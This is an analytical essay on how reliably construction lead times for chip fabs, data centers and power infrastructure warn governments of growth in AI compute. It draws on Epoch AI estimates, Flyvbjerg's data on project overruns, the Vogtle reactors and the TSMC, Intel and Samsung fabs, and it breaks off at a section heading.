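# How reliably construction lead times give warning of growth in AI compute

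## What construction lead times are and how they could give warning

The lead time of a construction project is the time from the decision to build something to the day it works. Lead times matter to AI policy because the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Compute requires chip factories, data centers, and the power stations and lines that supply the data centers. These take months or years to build and are hard to hide during construction. Some researchers infer that if a big jump in AI capability requires a big jump in compute, and that requires new construction, then a government that monitors construction sites should learn of the jump well before it happens.

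Every step in that inference has exceptions, and their size decides how much notice a government can count on.

### Why AI progress has followed compute

To train an AI model, chips carry out a vast number of arithmetic operations that fit the model to its data. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) say the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Developers kept paying for more compute because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's score on its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text, improves predictably as the number of operations rises.

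Most of the extra operations came from bigger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 systems, reports that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

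How tightly capability follows compute is harder to settle. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked with a measure from the evaluator METR called the time horizon: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute for research also grew at a steady rate. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute too. It follows that

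$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

where Y is the time horizon, E is compute for experiments, C is compute for training and c is a constant. Halve the growth rate of compute and the growth rate of the time horizon halves as well.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute along roughly a straight line, and one slope for all the data explained about 91% of the variation. They do not call this decisive, since it rests on two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. Their model also assumes that compute, not research labor, limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors on existing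 chips. If that assumption fails, capability could jump without any new construction.

### From chip factory to running server

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer in a fab, or chip factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication, according to the research organization Epoch AI. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, to print the finest patterns on the wafer. The finished piece of silicon, called the logic die, needs fast memory right beside it. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins the die and memory on a thin wiring layer, a step called advanced packaging.

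Turning a finished wafer into a shipped chip is fairly quick. In its estimates of chip supply, Epoch AI assumes that the wafer leaves the fab about 10 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that memory and packaging come in about 8 weeks before. Someone who could see wafers leaving TSMC's fabs would therefore get two or three months' notice of a given chip. Adding capacity takes years, though the pace varies. TSMC's packaging lines could handle 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly five times as many.

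The bottleneck in the supply chain also changes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory did during 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to continue through 2027. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) also expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reported that the head of the Taiwanese firm Team Group thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028.

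The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, by Epoch AI's estimate. They could therefore get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. In principle, their wafer supply could have grown about eightfold this way, without any new fab construction for satellites to detect. Epoch AI expects this room for growth to shrink over the next few years as newer AI chips take a larger share of the most advanced production lines.

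Finished chips go into servers, which are mounted in racks in a data center with its own cooling and networking. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is on to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network, and longer if there is no sign yet of cooling or power equipment. Power can come from the grid, which requires interconnection (permission and equipment to hook up a large user), or from on-site generators, usually gas turbines. This end of the chain is often the slowest. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of an IEA report, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines, compared with one to two for high-end memory. These bottlenecks explain why the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its central outlook for data center demand in 2030 close to the previous year's, even though spending has risen sharply.

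### The argument that compute is visible

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for watching compute, and credits T. Hwang (2018) as one of the first to see the point. It compares compute with the other two things AI needs, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy almost for free once they are out. Chips are physical objects. Outsiders can detect large collections of them, owners can keep other people from using them, and anyone with access can count them and add up their specifications. Very few companies make them.

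Warning depends mostly on the first of these properties, detectability. Sastry and colleagues point to the physical footprint of large clusters. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. The building can cover several football fields and needs permits and a power allocation, which is a complicated process. They suggest that policymakers use such information to forecast which actors will matter and what AI might be able to do in coming years. The short supply chain also helps. They think it would be extremely hard to build a rogue fab that could make untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art.

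They acknowledge that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though at much higher cost, and that in 2024 they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. They also note that most large data centers hold ordinary servers, so finding a building does not show that AI runs in it.

The argument also weakens quickly as sites get smaller. Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100 at its peak 8-bit speed. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the local utility would notice such a load but could not distinguish it from that of a paper mill, a smelter or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US energy officials have identified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a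 similar case for a site with 5,000 H100s, which draws around 6 megawatts, and concludes that inspectors should track chips instead of buildings. As hardware improves, the same amount of computation needs less power, which makes small sites even harder to find.

None of this matters much if frontier work stays in giant sites. Heim and colleagues think it will for as long as extra compute keeps improving models, because the few actors with the most compute will then produce the most capable models. Training spread over the ordinary internet has not changed that so far. Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way used about a thousand times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

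### Epoch AI's table of lead times

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published estimates of these lead times in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. They sort the obstacles by how much an AI company wants to invest in compute when each one starts to limit the company. The dollar figures are these investment levels, not the price of the fab or the power plant.

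| What the company needs | Its investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
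| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

These lead times are judgments based on a handful of cases. The half year for buying chips is based on a Meta order for 10,000 chips and on analysts' reports of delivery times. The two years for a fab upgrade include 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver its machines, plus time to install them and raise the share of chips that work. Power plants in the US have taken two to six years, and Edelman and Ho chose the low end because they thought AI companies' demand would remove some obstacles. They also leaned toward a shorter time for very large data centers, since a developer can put up several buildings at once.

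The paper's lead times also start and end at unusual points. In general, they run from the planning of a project to build a new AI model to the model's deployment. For a fab, they start when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it and end somewhere between the first chips and full production. The paper acknowledges that the term is tricky to define. Anyone who uses the numbers for another purpose has to keep these endpoints in mind.

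Edelman and Ho's main claim, which they derive from the table, is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The middle of the table fits this claim. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint for buying chips is about $170 million, with a lead time of half a year, and the midpoint for a very large data center is about $17 billion, with a lead time of two and a half years, so spending a hundred times as much adds two years. The last two rows fit less well, because a fab upgrade takes no longer than many data centers, while the last tenfold step, to a new fab, adds two or three years by itself.

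Edelman and Ho use lead times to forecast growth in compute. They argue that investors will not fund a thousandfold increase all at once while returns are uncertain. Investors will instead scale up about tenfold at a time and check the results after each step, so growth slows if each step takes longer than the last. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. It would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if that trend continued, and around 2035 with the longer lead times. A government could use the same relationship for warning, since larger increases require construction to start earlier.

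Edelman and Ho give several reasons to treat the claim with caution. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when they would have expected a project of that scale to take two years. A developer can start on permits before the funding arrives, and a government in a hurry could spend more to speed up construction. They also say the effect might be 4 months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which is odd because their best guess elsewhere in the article is a year. The claim can be checked against the satellite record. By November 2026 the largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

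### Warning window and usable window

A lead time starts with the decision to build, which outsiders rarely see, so a government gets less warning than the full lead time. The warning window runs from the day an outsider could first see the capacity coming to the day it goes into use. The usable window is the warning window minus the time the government needs to decide and act.

Suppose a company decides in month 0 to build a data center. For six months it buys land and orders equipment through intermediaries, and nobody notices. In month 6, satellite images show bulldozers on the site. In month 24 the computers start work. The lead time is 24 months and the warning window is 18. If the government needs 12 months to agree on a rule and bring it into force, its usable window is 6 months.

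*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies a similar subtraction to a model of two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Its "response window" is the time a country that secretly resumes work would need to catch up with the frozen frontier, minus the other country's delay in acting once it discovers the work. With compute doubling every six months, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years in, even though the capability gap is the same. These figures come from assumed inputs and illustrate a mechanism. Edelman and Ho, by contrast, have larger steps taking longer, because the two count the time to build compute that does not exist yet. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during the pause, and the cheating country only has to switch it to another task.

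### What a warning has to get right

A reliable warning correctly predicts that capacity is coming, when it will start operating, how much there will be, and who it is for. A forecast can be right about only some of these.

Announcements are poor evidence of whether capacity will be built at all. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power at data centers but had only 5.6 gigawatts under construction. Visible construction is much stronger evidence, but it comes later.

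The date a data center starts operating is ambiguous. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it draws power and others when its computers come online. A large campus also opens one building at a time. Epoch AI therefore records first operation and the first full gigawatt as separate events.

Most outside evidence of how much compute a site will hold concerns electricity. Total facility power includes cooling and other loads, and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, the capacity of the computers alone. Chips also improve during construction. Pilz and colleagues found that leading systems' computation per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 each year, so a building that receives its chips two years later than planned could hold about 1.8 times the compute with the same power.

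A data center's user is the hardest thing to identify from outside. Most AI development happens on rented chips, as Sastry and colleagues observe, so knowing who owns a data center may reveal little about who trains what inside. Much of the world's AI compute does not go to the leading AI companies, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their own compute faster than the world total was growing. One company's capacity can therefore grow sharply in a year when global construction looks ordinary.

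A mistake about the date can help or hurt a government, depending on whether the estimate is too early or too late. The following examples use the same invented data center and keep the government's 12 months, changing one thing at a time.

| Case | First visible (month) | In use (month) | Warning window | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Nine months late | 6 | 33 | 27 | 15 |
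| Built in 10 months | 6 | 16 | 10 | −2 |
| Hidden until month 15 | 15 | 24 | 9 | −3 |

A late project gives the government more time than it expected, and a fast or hidden one gives it less. If too little time is left, the computers will be running before the rule is in force. An average forecast error of nine months is hard to interpret without knowing whether projects finished earlier or later than forecast. Large construction projects have long tended to finish late.

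Construction delays also cause problems, though milder ones. A government that prepares for new compute in month 24 and sees none until month 33 has spent money and lost credibility, and it may pay less attention to the next forecast. A late building does not always delay the compute, because the owner can send the chips to another site that is ready.

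## Overruns in power plants and other large projects

Since the 1990s, Bent Flyvbjerg, an emeritus professor at Oxford's business school, has collected the planned and actual results of more than 16,000 large projects from 136 countries. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with Dan Gardner, 91.5% of the projects went over budget, finished late or both.

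That figure combines cost and schedule, which limits its use for judging how much warning construction gives. A power station that opens on time at twice its planned cost counts as a failure, even though it gave the expected notice. Schedule figures need to be considered separately, and they vary widely between kinds of project.

### How late each kind of project finishes

Nuclear projects take 65% longer than planned on average, according to Flyvbjerg, quoted in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) had already published the same figure, alongside figures for other kinds of project, in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam. They measure from the decision to build to the start of commercial operation, so their durations cover the full lead time.

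| Project type | Projects in sample | Average schedule overrun | Share finishing late | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% | 1% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% | 24% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% | 13% |
| Tunnels | 56 | 22% | 50% | 38% |
| Bridges | 51 | 23% | 74% | 32% |
| Coal, gas and oil power | 124 | 36% | 76% | 31% |
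| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 80% | 96% |
| Rail | 308 | 48% | 80% | 41% |
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% | 122% |

Data centers do not appear in this table or in the newer one in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), which ranks 23 project types by cost overrun alone. The closest types in the newer table are buildings, with an average cost overrun of 58%, and IT projects, with 73%. Neither is a good stand-in for a hall full of servers with its own substation. Anyone applying Flyvbjerg's data to AI infrastructure therefore has to choose a comparison, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

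The samples may also be unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues include only projects with reliable written records, and they suspect that owners who keep such records manage projects better than most, in which case typical overruns are worse than the samples show. But they also draw on auditors' reports, and auditors presumably take more interest in projects that have gone wrong, which would bias the samples the other way.

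Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University published a second large record in 2025, covering 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. In a summary for the university, Laura Hurley reports that the average project cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer than planned. The trade outlet pv magazine gives the 40% as extra time, apparently by mistake, since Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* also gives it as a cost figure, 40.6%. Together the projects cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of about two-thirds. This is well above the 40% average for single projects, so the more expensive projects must have had larger percentage overruns.

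Nuclear plants finished 35 months late on average, hydroelectric projects 27 months and geothermal plants 11 months, while solar plants and transmission lines slipped by about a month, if at all. As a share of the planned schedule, however, the geothermal overrun was 58.8%, close to the 64% for nuclear power. Dividing the average delay by the percentage overrun suggests that the typical geothermal plant was planned to take about 19 months, against about 55 for a nuclear plant. So even a project planned to take less than two years can run over by more than half.

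The nuclear figures from Oxford and Boston are almost the same (65% and 64%), but the two databases probably share many reactors, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent data.

### The extreme cases

Fat tails make these averages hard to use. For example, strategy+business reports that 18% of IT projects go more than 50% over budget, and those projects overrun by 447% on average.

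Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe such extremes with a Pareto distribution. If X is actual cost divided by planned cost, the chance that a project in the tail exceeds some value x is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where x₀ is the point at which the tail begins and α determines how fast it thins out. With a large α, extreme overruns quickly become rare. For solar, wind, transmission and pipeline projects taken together, the fit gave an α of 2.63, which means that a project is about six times less likely to cost four times its budget than twice its budget. For the other 19 types together α was 0.97, and there the fourfold overrun is only about half as likely as the twofold one. Below an α of 1 the distribution has no finite mean. However many finished projects someone collects, the next one can be large enough to shift the average.

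The 0.97 probably reflects IT projects more than physical construction, because IT projects make up more than half of the group behind it (5,360 of 10,399). *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compared 23 project types and found that only IT had an α of 1 or less. Without the IT projects, the group's average cost overrun falls from 54% to about 33%. Dams and reactors still have fat tails, but less extreme ones than IT projects.

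Schedule overruns also seem to have thinner tails than cost overruns, at least for dams. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample, the largest cost overrun was 5,142% and the largest schedule overrun was 402%. They class schedule overruns of 127% or more as outliers, and about 6% of the dams had one.

Delays give a government more notice, so projects that finish early matter more to it. The quickest dam in the sample opened 29% sooner than planned. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted their tail distributions only to projects that went over budget, so those fits don't show how often builders finish ahead of plan.

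### Why plans are too short

In 2004 Ontario Power Generation approved a 10-kilometer water tunnel at Niagara and expected to finish it in the fall of 2009. Its analysts allowed 36 weeks for delays on the tunneling contract, which they believed gave them a 90% chance of meeting the target. The tunnel opened in March 2013, 42 months late. The company blamed the rock, which had slowed the boring machine to about 6 meters a day instead of more than 14.

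Flyvbjerg and Budzier do not dispute that the rock was bad, but they say tunnelers often meet bad rock and the plan should have allowed for it. 80% of the dams were late, and the average overrun stayed about the same for 60 years. If overruns came from bad luck or honest error, they argue, about as many dams would finish early as late, and forecasts would improve as planners learned. They conclude that planners' estimates are biased toward optimism, and they give two reasons.

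Optimism and strategic misrepresentation both make published completion dates too early. Optimistic people imagine how a task will go if nothing much interferes, and they neglect what happened last time. Friedemann's extracts include an experiment in which people named a date by which they were 99% sure to finish a task, and only 45% of them met it. In strategic misrepresentation, planners deliberately understate time and cost because a modest-looking project is more likely to win approval. The politicians who back such a plan have often left office before anyone can check it, and contractors who bid too low often face penalties that are small compared with the profit. Misrepresentation matters more than optimism when the political stakes are high, and less when they are low.

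Flyvbjerg adds a third cause, the nature of the project itself. A nuclear plant is usually a one-off, designed for its site and made of a vast number of special parts that all have to work together. Its builders cannot experiment, and few have built one before. A long schedule also leaves more time for a recession, an election or an accident elsewhere to disrupt the work.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to data centers. Developers compete for tenants, lenders and power, so they have reason to announce early completion dates. They also have strong reasons to meet those dates. The construction software company Archdesk estimates that a 60-megawatt data center loses about $14.2 million in revenue for each month of delay. But delays are also expensive for reactor owners, who pay interest on billions of dollars of debt, and 93% of their projects still finished late.

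Very long reactor construction times seem to have become rarer, which challenges the claim in Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that overruns had "stayed high and constant" for 70 years. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's database, 84% of the 628 reactors that joined a grid between the 1950s and 2020 took less than nine years from the first concrete to commercial operation, and only 19 took more than 15. Construction of all 19 began between 1965 and 1986, and most of them ran into some upheaval outside the project: the oil crises, the Latin American debt crisis, the Iranian revolution, or the collapse of the Soviet Union. Of the reactors started after 1987, only two took more than ten years.

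These findings can both be true because they measure different things. A reactor that takes eight years instead of a planned five counts as a normal build in one and a 60% overrun in the other. Much of the improvement may also come from the shift of most construction to Asia after the 1980s. Still, the reactor record undermines the idea that large projects inherently run late. In a country with steady demand, state financing and experienced builders, even a reactor can be built on a fairly predictable schedule, so a government monitoring that country from outside has less reason to expect delays to give it extra warning.

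The same database shows that builders abandoned or suspended about 12% of reactor projects after construction began. These projects gave false warning of new capacity, but tables of overruns leave them out because a project without a completion date has no overrun.

### Reference class forecasting

If planners' estimates are consistently too optimistic, a forecaster can do better by ignoring the plan's details at first and looking at how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg and Budzier call this reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects at least 20 or 30 finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each one missed its estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly. Any final adjustment for special features of the new project requires hard evidence, because otherwise the optimism returns.

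Planners can use overruns on past projects to adjust the estimate for a new one. Half of past dams cost at most 34% more than originally estimated, so adding 34% to a new dam's budget gives an even chance of staying within it. An 80% chance requires adding 104%. The same method works for construction time but is used less often for that. The UK Treasury has asked for adjustments of this kind since 2003, but officials usually apply them only to cost.

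The method strictly requires measuring every project's overrun from the same point. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say the most common mistake is to correct an early, rough plan with overruns measured from a late, detailed contract, which makes the correction much too small. For data centers, the same mistake would be to correct a date from a press release with delays measured from groundbreaking.

A government that wants warning needs to know how early a project could start working, whereas an investor worries about how late it might be and chooses an estimate with an 80% chance of holding. For reactors, the planned date is close to the answer the government needs, because only about 7% finished by then. It cannot rely on the planned date for solar plants, because 78% were on time or early.

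### Two reactors in Georgia

Georgia Power and its partners started work in 2009 on two reactors at Plant Vogtle, the first in the United States to use Westinghouse's AP1000 design. The US Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) gives the original cost estimate as $14 billion and the original start dates as 2016 for Unit 3 and 2017 for Unit 4. The official start dates then slipped repeatedly.

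| Forecast | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | April 2016 | 2017 |
| First revision | December 2017 | December 2018 |
| Second revision | June 2019 | June 2020 |
| Regulator's order, January 2018 | November 2021 | November 2022 |
| Outside monitor, June 2018 | March 2023 | March 2024 |
| Actual start | July 2023 | April 2024 |

Around the time of the first revision, the team of the state's independent construction monitor found it "impossible to determine a reasonable forecast range" for the project's dates, according to Power Magazine's *Construction Monitor*. ENR's *Construction Delays Stressing Vogtle Project's Economics* reports that by the second revision, regulators were hearing arguments about whether finishing the plant made economic sense. Westinghouse declared bankruptcy in March 2017, and Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over management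 of the project.

Unit 3 started more than seven years after its first scheduled date, and its lead time, counted from 2009, roughly doubled. The Associated Press put the final cost at $31 billion, according to WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*, or nearly $35 billion including the $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid to leave the contract.

The later forecasts are more instructive because the planners could learn from the earlier ones. In January 2018, when the site was eight years old, the regulator approved a new schedule with 46 months left for Unit 3. The work took another 66 months, an overrun of more than 40%. The company estimated that the pandemic caused at most four months of the delay.

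Engineers hired by the regulator's staff, who had reviewed other AP1000 projects, predicted the completion dates much better. According to Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), in June 2018 they thought the official dates were unachievable and that March 2023 and March 2024 were more reasonable. Those dates, forecast five years or more before the units were finished, were off by about four months for Unit 3 and one month for Unit 4. This is the group's own account of its forecast, and it did worse on cost: it thought $17.1 billion (without financing) was achievable, and the project went about $4 billion over. But the group had access to the schedules, knew how similar projects had gone, and thought the utility kept overstating its progress.

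Anyone driving past could see that reactors were coming. Seeing them gave almost no information about when.

### Waiting for turbines, transformers and the grid

A power project can also take a long time without running late. If a manufacturer quotes five years for a gas turbine and the planner schedules five years, a five-year delivery is not an overrun. Atif Ansar, who worked with Flyvbjerg's group on dams and co-founded the scheduling company Foresight, makes this distinction in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*. He says that power and supply-chain waits are known quantities, and that developers get into trouble by leaving them out of the plan.

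The IEA puts the wait at five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers. Archdesk gives 18 months as the typical quote for high-capacity transformers in 2026. The difference may come from the size of the equipment or from when the clock starts. A builder with a 24-month schedule can accommodate an 18-month wait by ordering within the first six months, but a three-year wait means ordering a year before the project formally begins.

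Connecting to the US grid takes longer still. Power Magazine cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count of about 2,300 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect, nearly double the country's installed capacity. Solar and wind projects waited five years or more, compared with two in 2008. These projects would supply power to the grid. Data centers, which draw power from it, go through a different process, and Fierce Network reports an estimate from the property firm CBRE that power constraints take two to six years to resolve. New lines are not relieving the pressure quickly. In 2024 US companies completed 322 miles of high-voltage line (345 kilovolts or more), against an annual federal target of 5,000.

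Long waits for equipment can give a government earlier warning of a project. If new turbines take five years and a building takes two, a developer who wants both ready at the same time has to order the turbines three years before breaking ground. A government with the power to inspect the manufacturer's order book could then find evidence of the project long before it showed up in satellite images, although the order may not show what the electricity is for.

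A company can also shorten or avoid the wait for a grid connection by buying someone else's place in the queue, taking over a site that is already connected, or installing temporary generators, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Average waits apply to buyers who join at the back of the queue, and the companies with the most to spend on AI are the least likely to do that.

### What an overrun does to the warning window

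The invented data center from the previous section shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The company plans to finish 24 months after deciding to build, outsiders can see the site from month 6, and the government needs 12 months to act. The table applies different overruns from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's record to this plan. Its last row uses the most extreme early finish among the dams.

| Schedule resembles | Overrun | In use (month) | Warning window (months) | Usable window (months) |
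|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average nuclear plant | 65% | 39.6 | 33.6 | 21.6 |
| Average coal, gas or oil plant | 36% | 32.6 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Average wind farm | 22% | 29.3 | 23.3 | 11.3 |
| Average solar plant | 0% | 24.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| Quickest dam | −29% | 17.0 | 11.0 | −1.0 |

The nuclear-like overrun lengthens the project by 65% but makes the usable window more than three times as long, because the government's 12 months stay the same and all the extra time is added to the window. Finishing six months ahead of plan, or 25% early, would eliminate the six-month window entirely.

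These figures assume that the whole slip happens after the site becomes visible. Some of it may come earlier, while the developer is negotiating with a utility or waiting for a permit. *The Data Center Delivery Problem*, a 2026 paper from nPlan, which sells schedule forecasts, reports that 88% of data center projects face delays before the foundations are in. If the entire nuclear-like slip fell before month 6 of the original plan, the site would become visible 15.6 months later than planned, and the warning window would still be 18 months. A government could recover some of that time by monitoring permit applications instead of construction activity.

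### Which projects a data center resembles

A large data center seems at first to resemble a solar farm. Its halls repeat one design, with the same racks, cooling units and backup generators, so a company that has built ten of them has learned things that reactor builders never get the chance to learn. Ansar says developers can work out one schedule carefully and reuse it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have a theory that fits this comparison. They call solar cells and wind turbines "modular natives", meaning building blocks that are modular from the start, and find that projects made from them overran their budgets by 12% on average, compared with 54% for everything else.

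One weak point of the theory is how they sorted the projects. As they acknowledge, they had no accepted way to measure modularity, so they took a table already ranked by cost overrun and classed the four types with the smallest overruns as modular. Roads came fifth, with a 15% overrun against 14% for pipelines, and went into the other group. This sorting guaranteed that the modular group would have smaller overruns. They also tested only cost, and the older schedule figures support the theory less well. Solar plants and transmission lines do finish close to plan, but wind farms run 22% late on average, about the same as tunnels and bridges, even though a tunnel is not modular in the way a row of turbines is.

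Direct evidence on data centers puts them nearer the middle of the table. Ansar told Fierce Network in 2025 that nine in ten are late, by 34% on average. nPlan finds that 60% slip by more than three months. Ansar's company and nPlan both earn their money from late projects, and their clients may not be typical. Still, 34% is almost exactly the figure for coal, gas and oil plants, which seems plausible because a data center can't fully operate until its slowest part is finished. The halls may be built as punctually as solar projects but have to wait for a substation, or for a gas plant that is as late as other gas plants tend to be. Separate data cover how much of the capacity due in 2026 has slipped.

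A government can reasonably start by assuming that a data center needing new power will take about a third longer than planned, and treat the planned date as the earliest completion date. These assumptions may not hold if the developer already has power, because the remaining work is repeatable and a determined builder can finish it much faster than an ordinary schedule would suggest, as xAI did with Colossus.

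A data center campus with eight or ten buildings can also open in smaller stages than a power plant. A reactor produces nothing until the last part works, so a nuclear plant can open in stages only by starting its reactors separately, as Vogtle did when Unit 3 began selling electricity nine months before Unit 4. A developer may correctly announce that a data center campus is a year late even though its first two halls have been training models for months.

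## Chip factories in Arizona, Ohio and Texas

A new leading-edge fab has the longest lead time in Epoch AI's table, so it should give the most warning. Three US projects provide a test: TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, Arizona; Intel's in New Albany, Ohio; and Samsung's in Taylor, Texas. All three companies have delayed their planned openings, though TSMC has since brought one forward.

### The dates and their revisions

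In May 2020, TSMC announced its first Arizona fab. It planned to start building in 2021 and to start production in 2024, at 20,000 wafers a month (TSMC, 2020). Work began in April 2021 on what its chairman, Mark Liu, called an "aggressive schedule" (Fierce Sensors, *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*). In July 2023 the company delayed mass production to 2025. Liu said too few workers in Arizona knew how to install equipment in a chip factory (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025*). TSMC sent hundreds of experienced people from Taiwan to help.

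By then TSMC had started a second fab, due to open in 2026 with its 3-nanometer process, a newer generation of manufacturing technology (TSMC, 2022). In early 2024 Liu delayed the opening by a year or two, and TSMC had not yet decided which technology to put in the building, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility*. TSMC later gave the date as 2028. In January 2026 Liu's successor, C.C. Wei, moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for chips, according to the news service Focus Taiwan.

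Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and expected to deliver chips in 2025. In 2024 it delayed the date to 2027 or 2028. In February 2025 it delayed it again, to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted production to start when there was market demand. EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026) describes workers installing a major steel truss in October 2026.

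Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021 and planned to open it in the second half of 2024. It later moved the opening to 2026 after struggling to find customers. Tesla then signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from the plant.

| Fab | First target | Later targets, in order | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 2024 | 2025 | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
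| TSMC Arizona, second | 2026 | 2027 or 2028; 2028; second half of 2027 | Tools arriving; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Intel Ohio, first | 2025 | 2027 or 2028; 2030 or 2031 | Steel frame going up |
| Samsung Taylor | Second half of 2024 | 2026 | Due to start by the end of 2026, with full production in early 2027 |

TSMC's first fab opened within its original target year, although the company had told investors for more than a year to expect 2025. NIST, the US agency that manages the site's subsidies, still gave the first half of 2025 as the opening date on a page with photographs from November 2024. Anyone who relied on that date would have expected the opening several months too late. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the fab's yields, the share of chips that work, as comparable to those in Taiwan.

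Reports on Samsung's Taylor fab show how loosely people use the phrase "start of production". In July 2026 a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that the design of Tesla's AI5 chip was finished and Taylor would make it, then deleted the post after the press noticed (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). In September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that production had begun. But in November, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) put even trial operations a month away, and in December, *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave early 2027 for full-scale production. These reports may all describe the same gradual start, but anyone who took the September report to mean that chips were shipping in volume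 would have been at least three months too early.

The AI5 is also a chip for self-driving systems. The Taylor factory will at first add little to the compute available for training the largest AI models.

### Delays that a company can reverse

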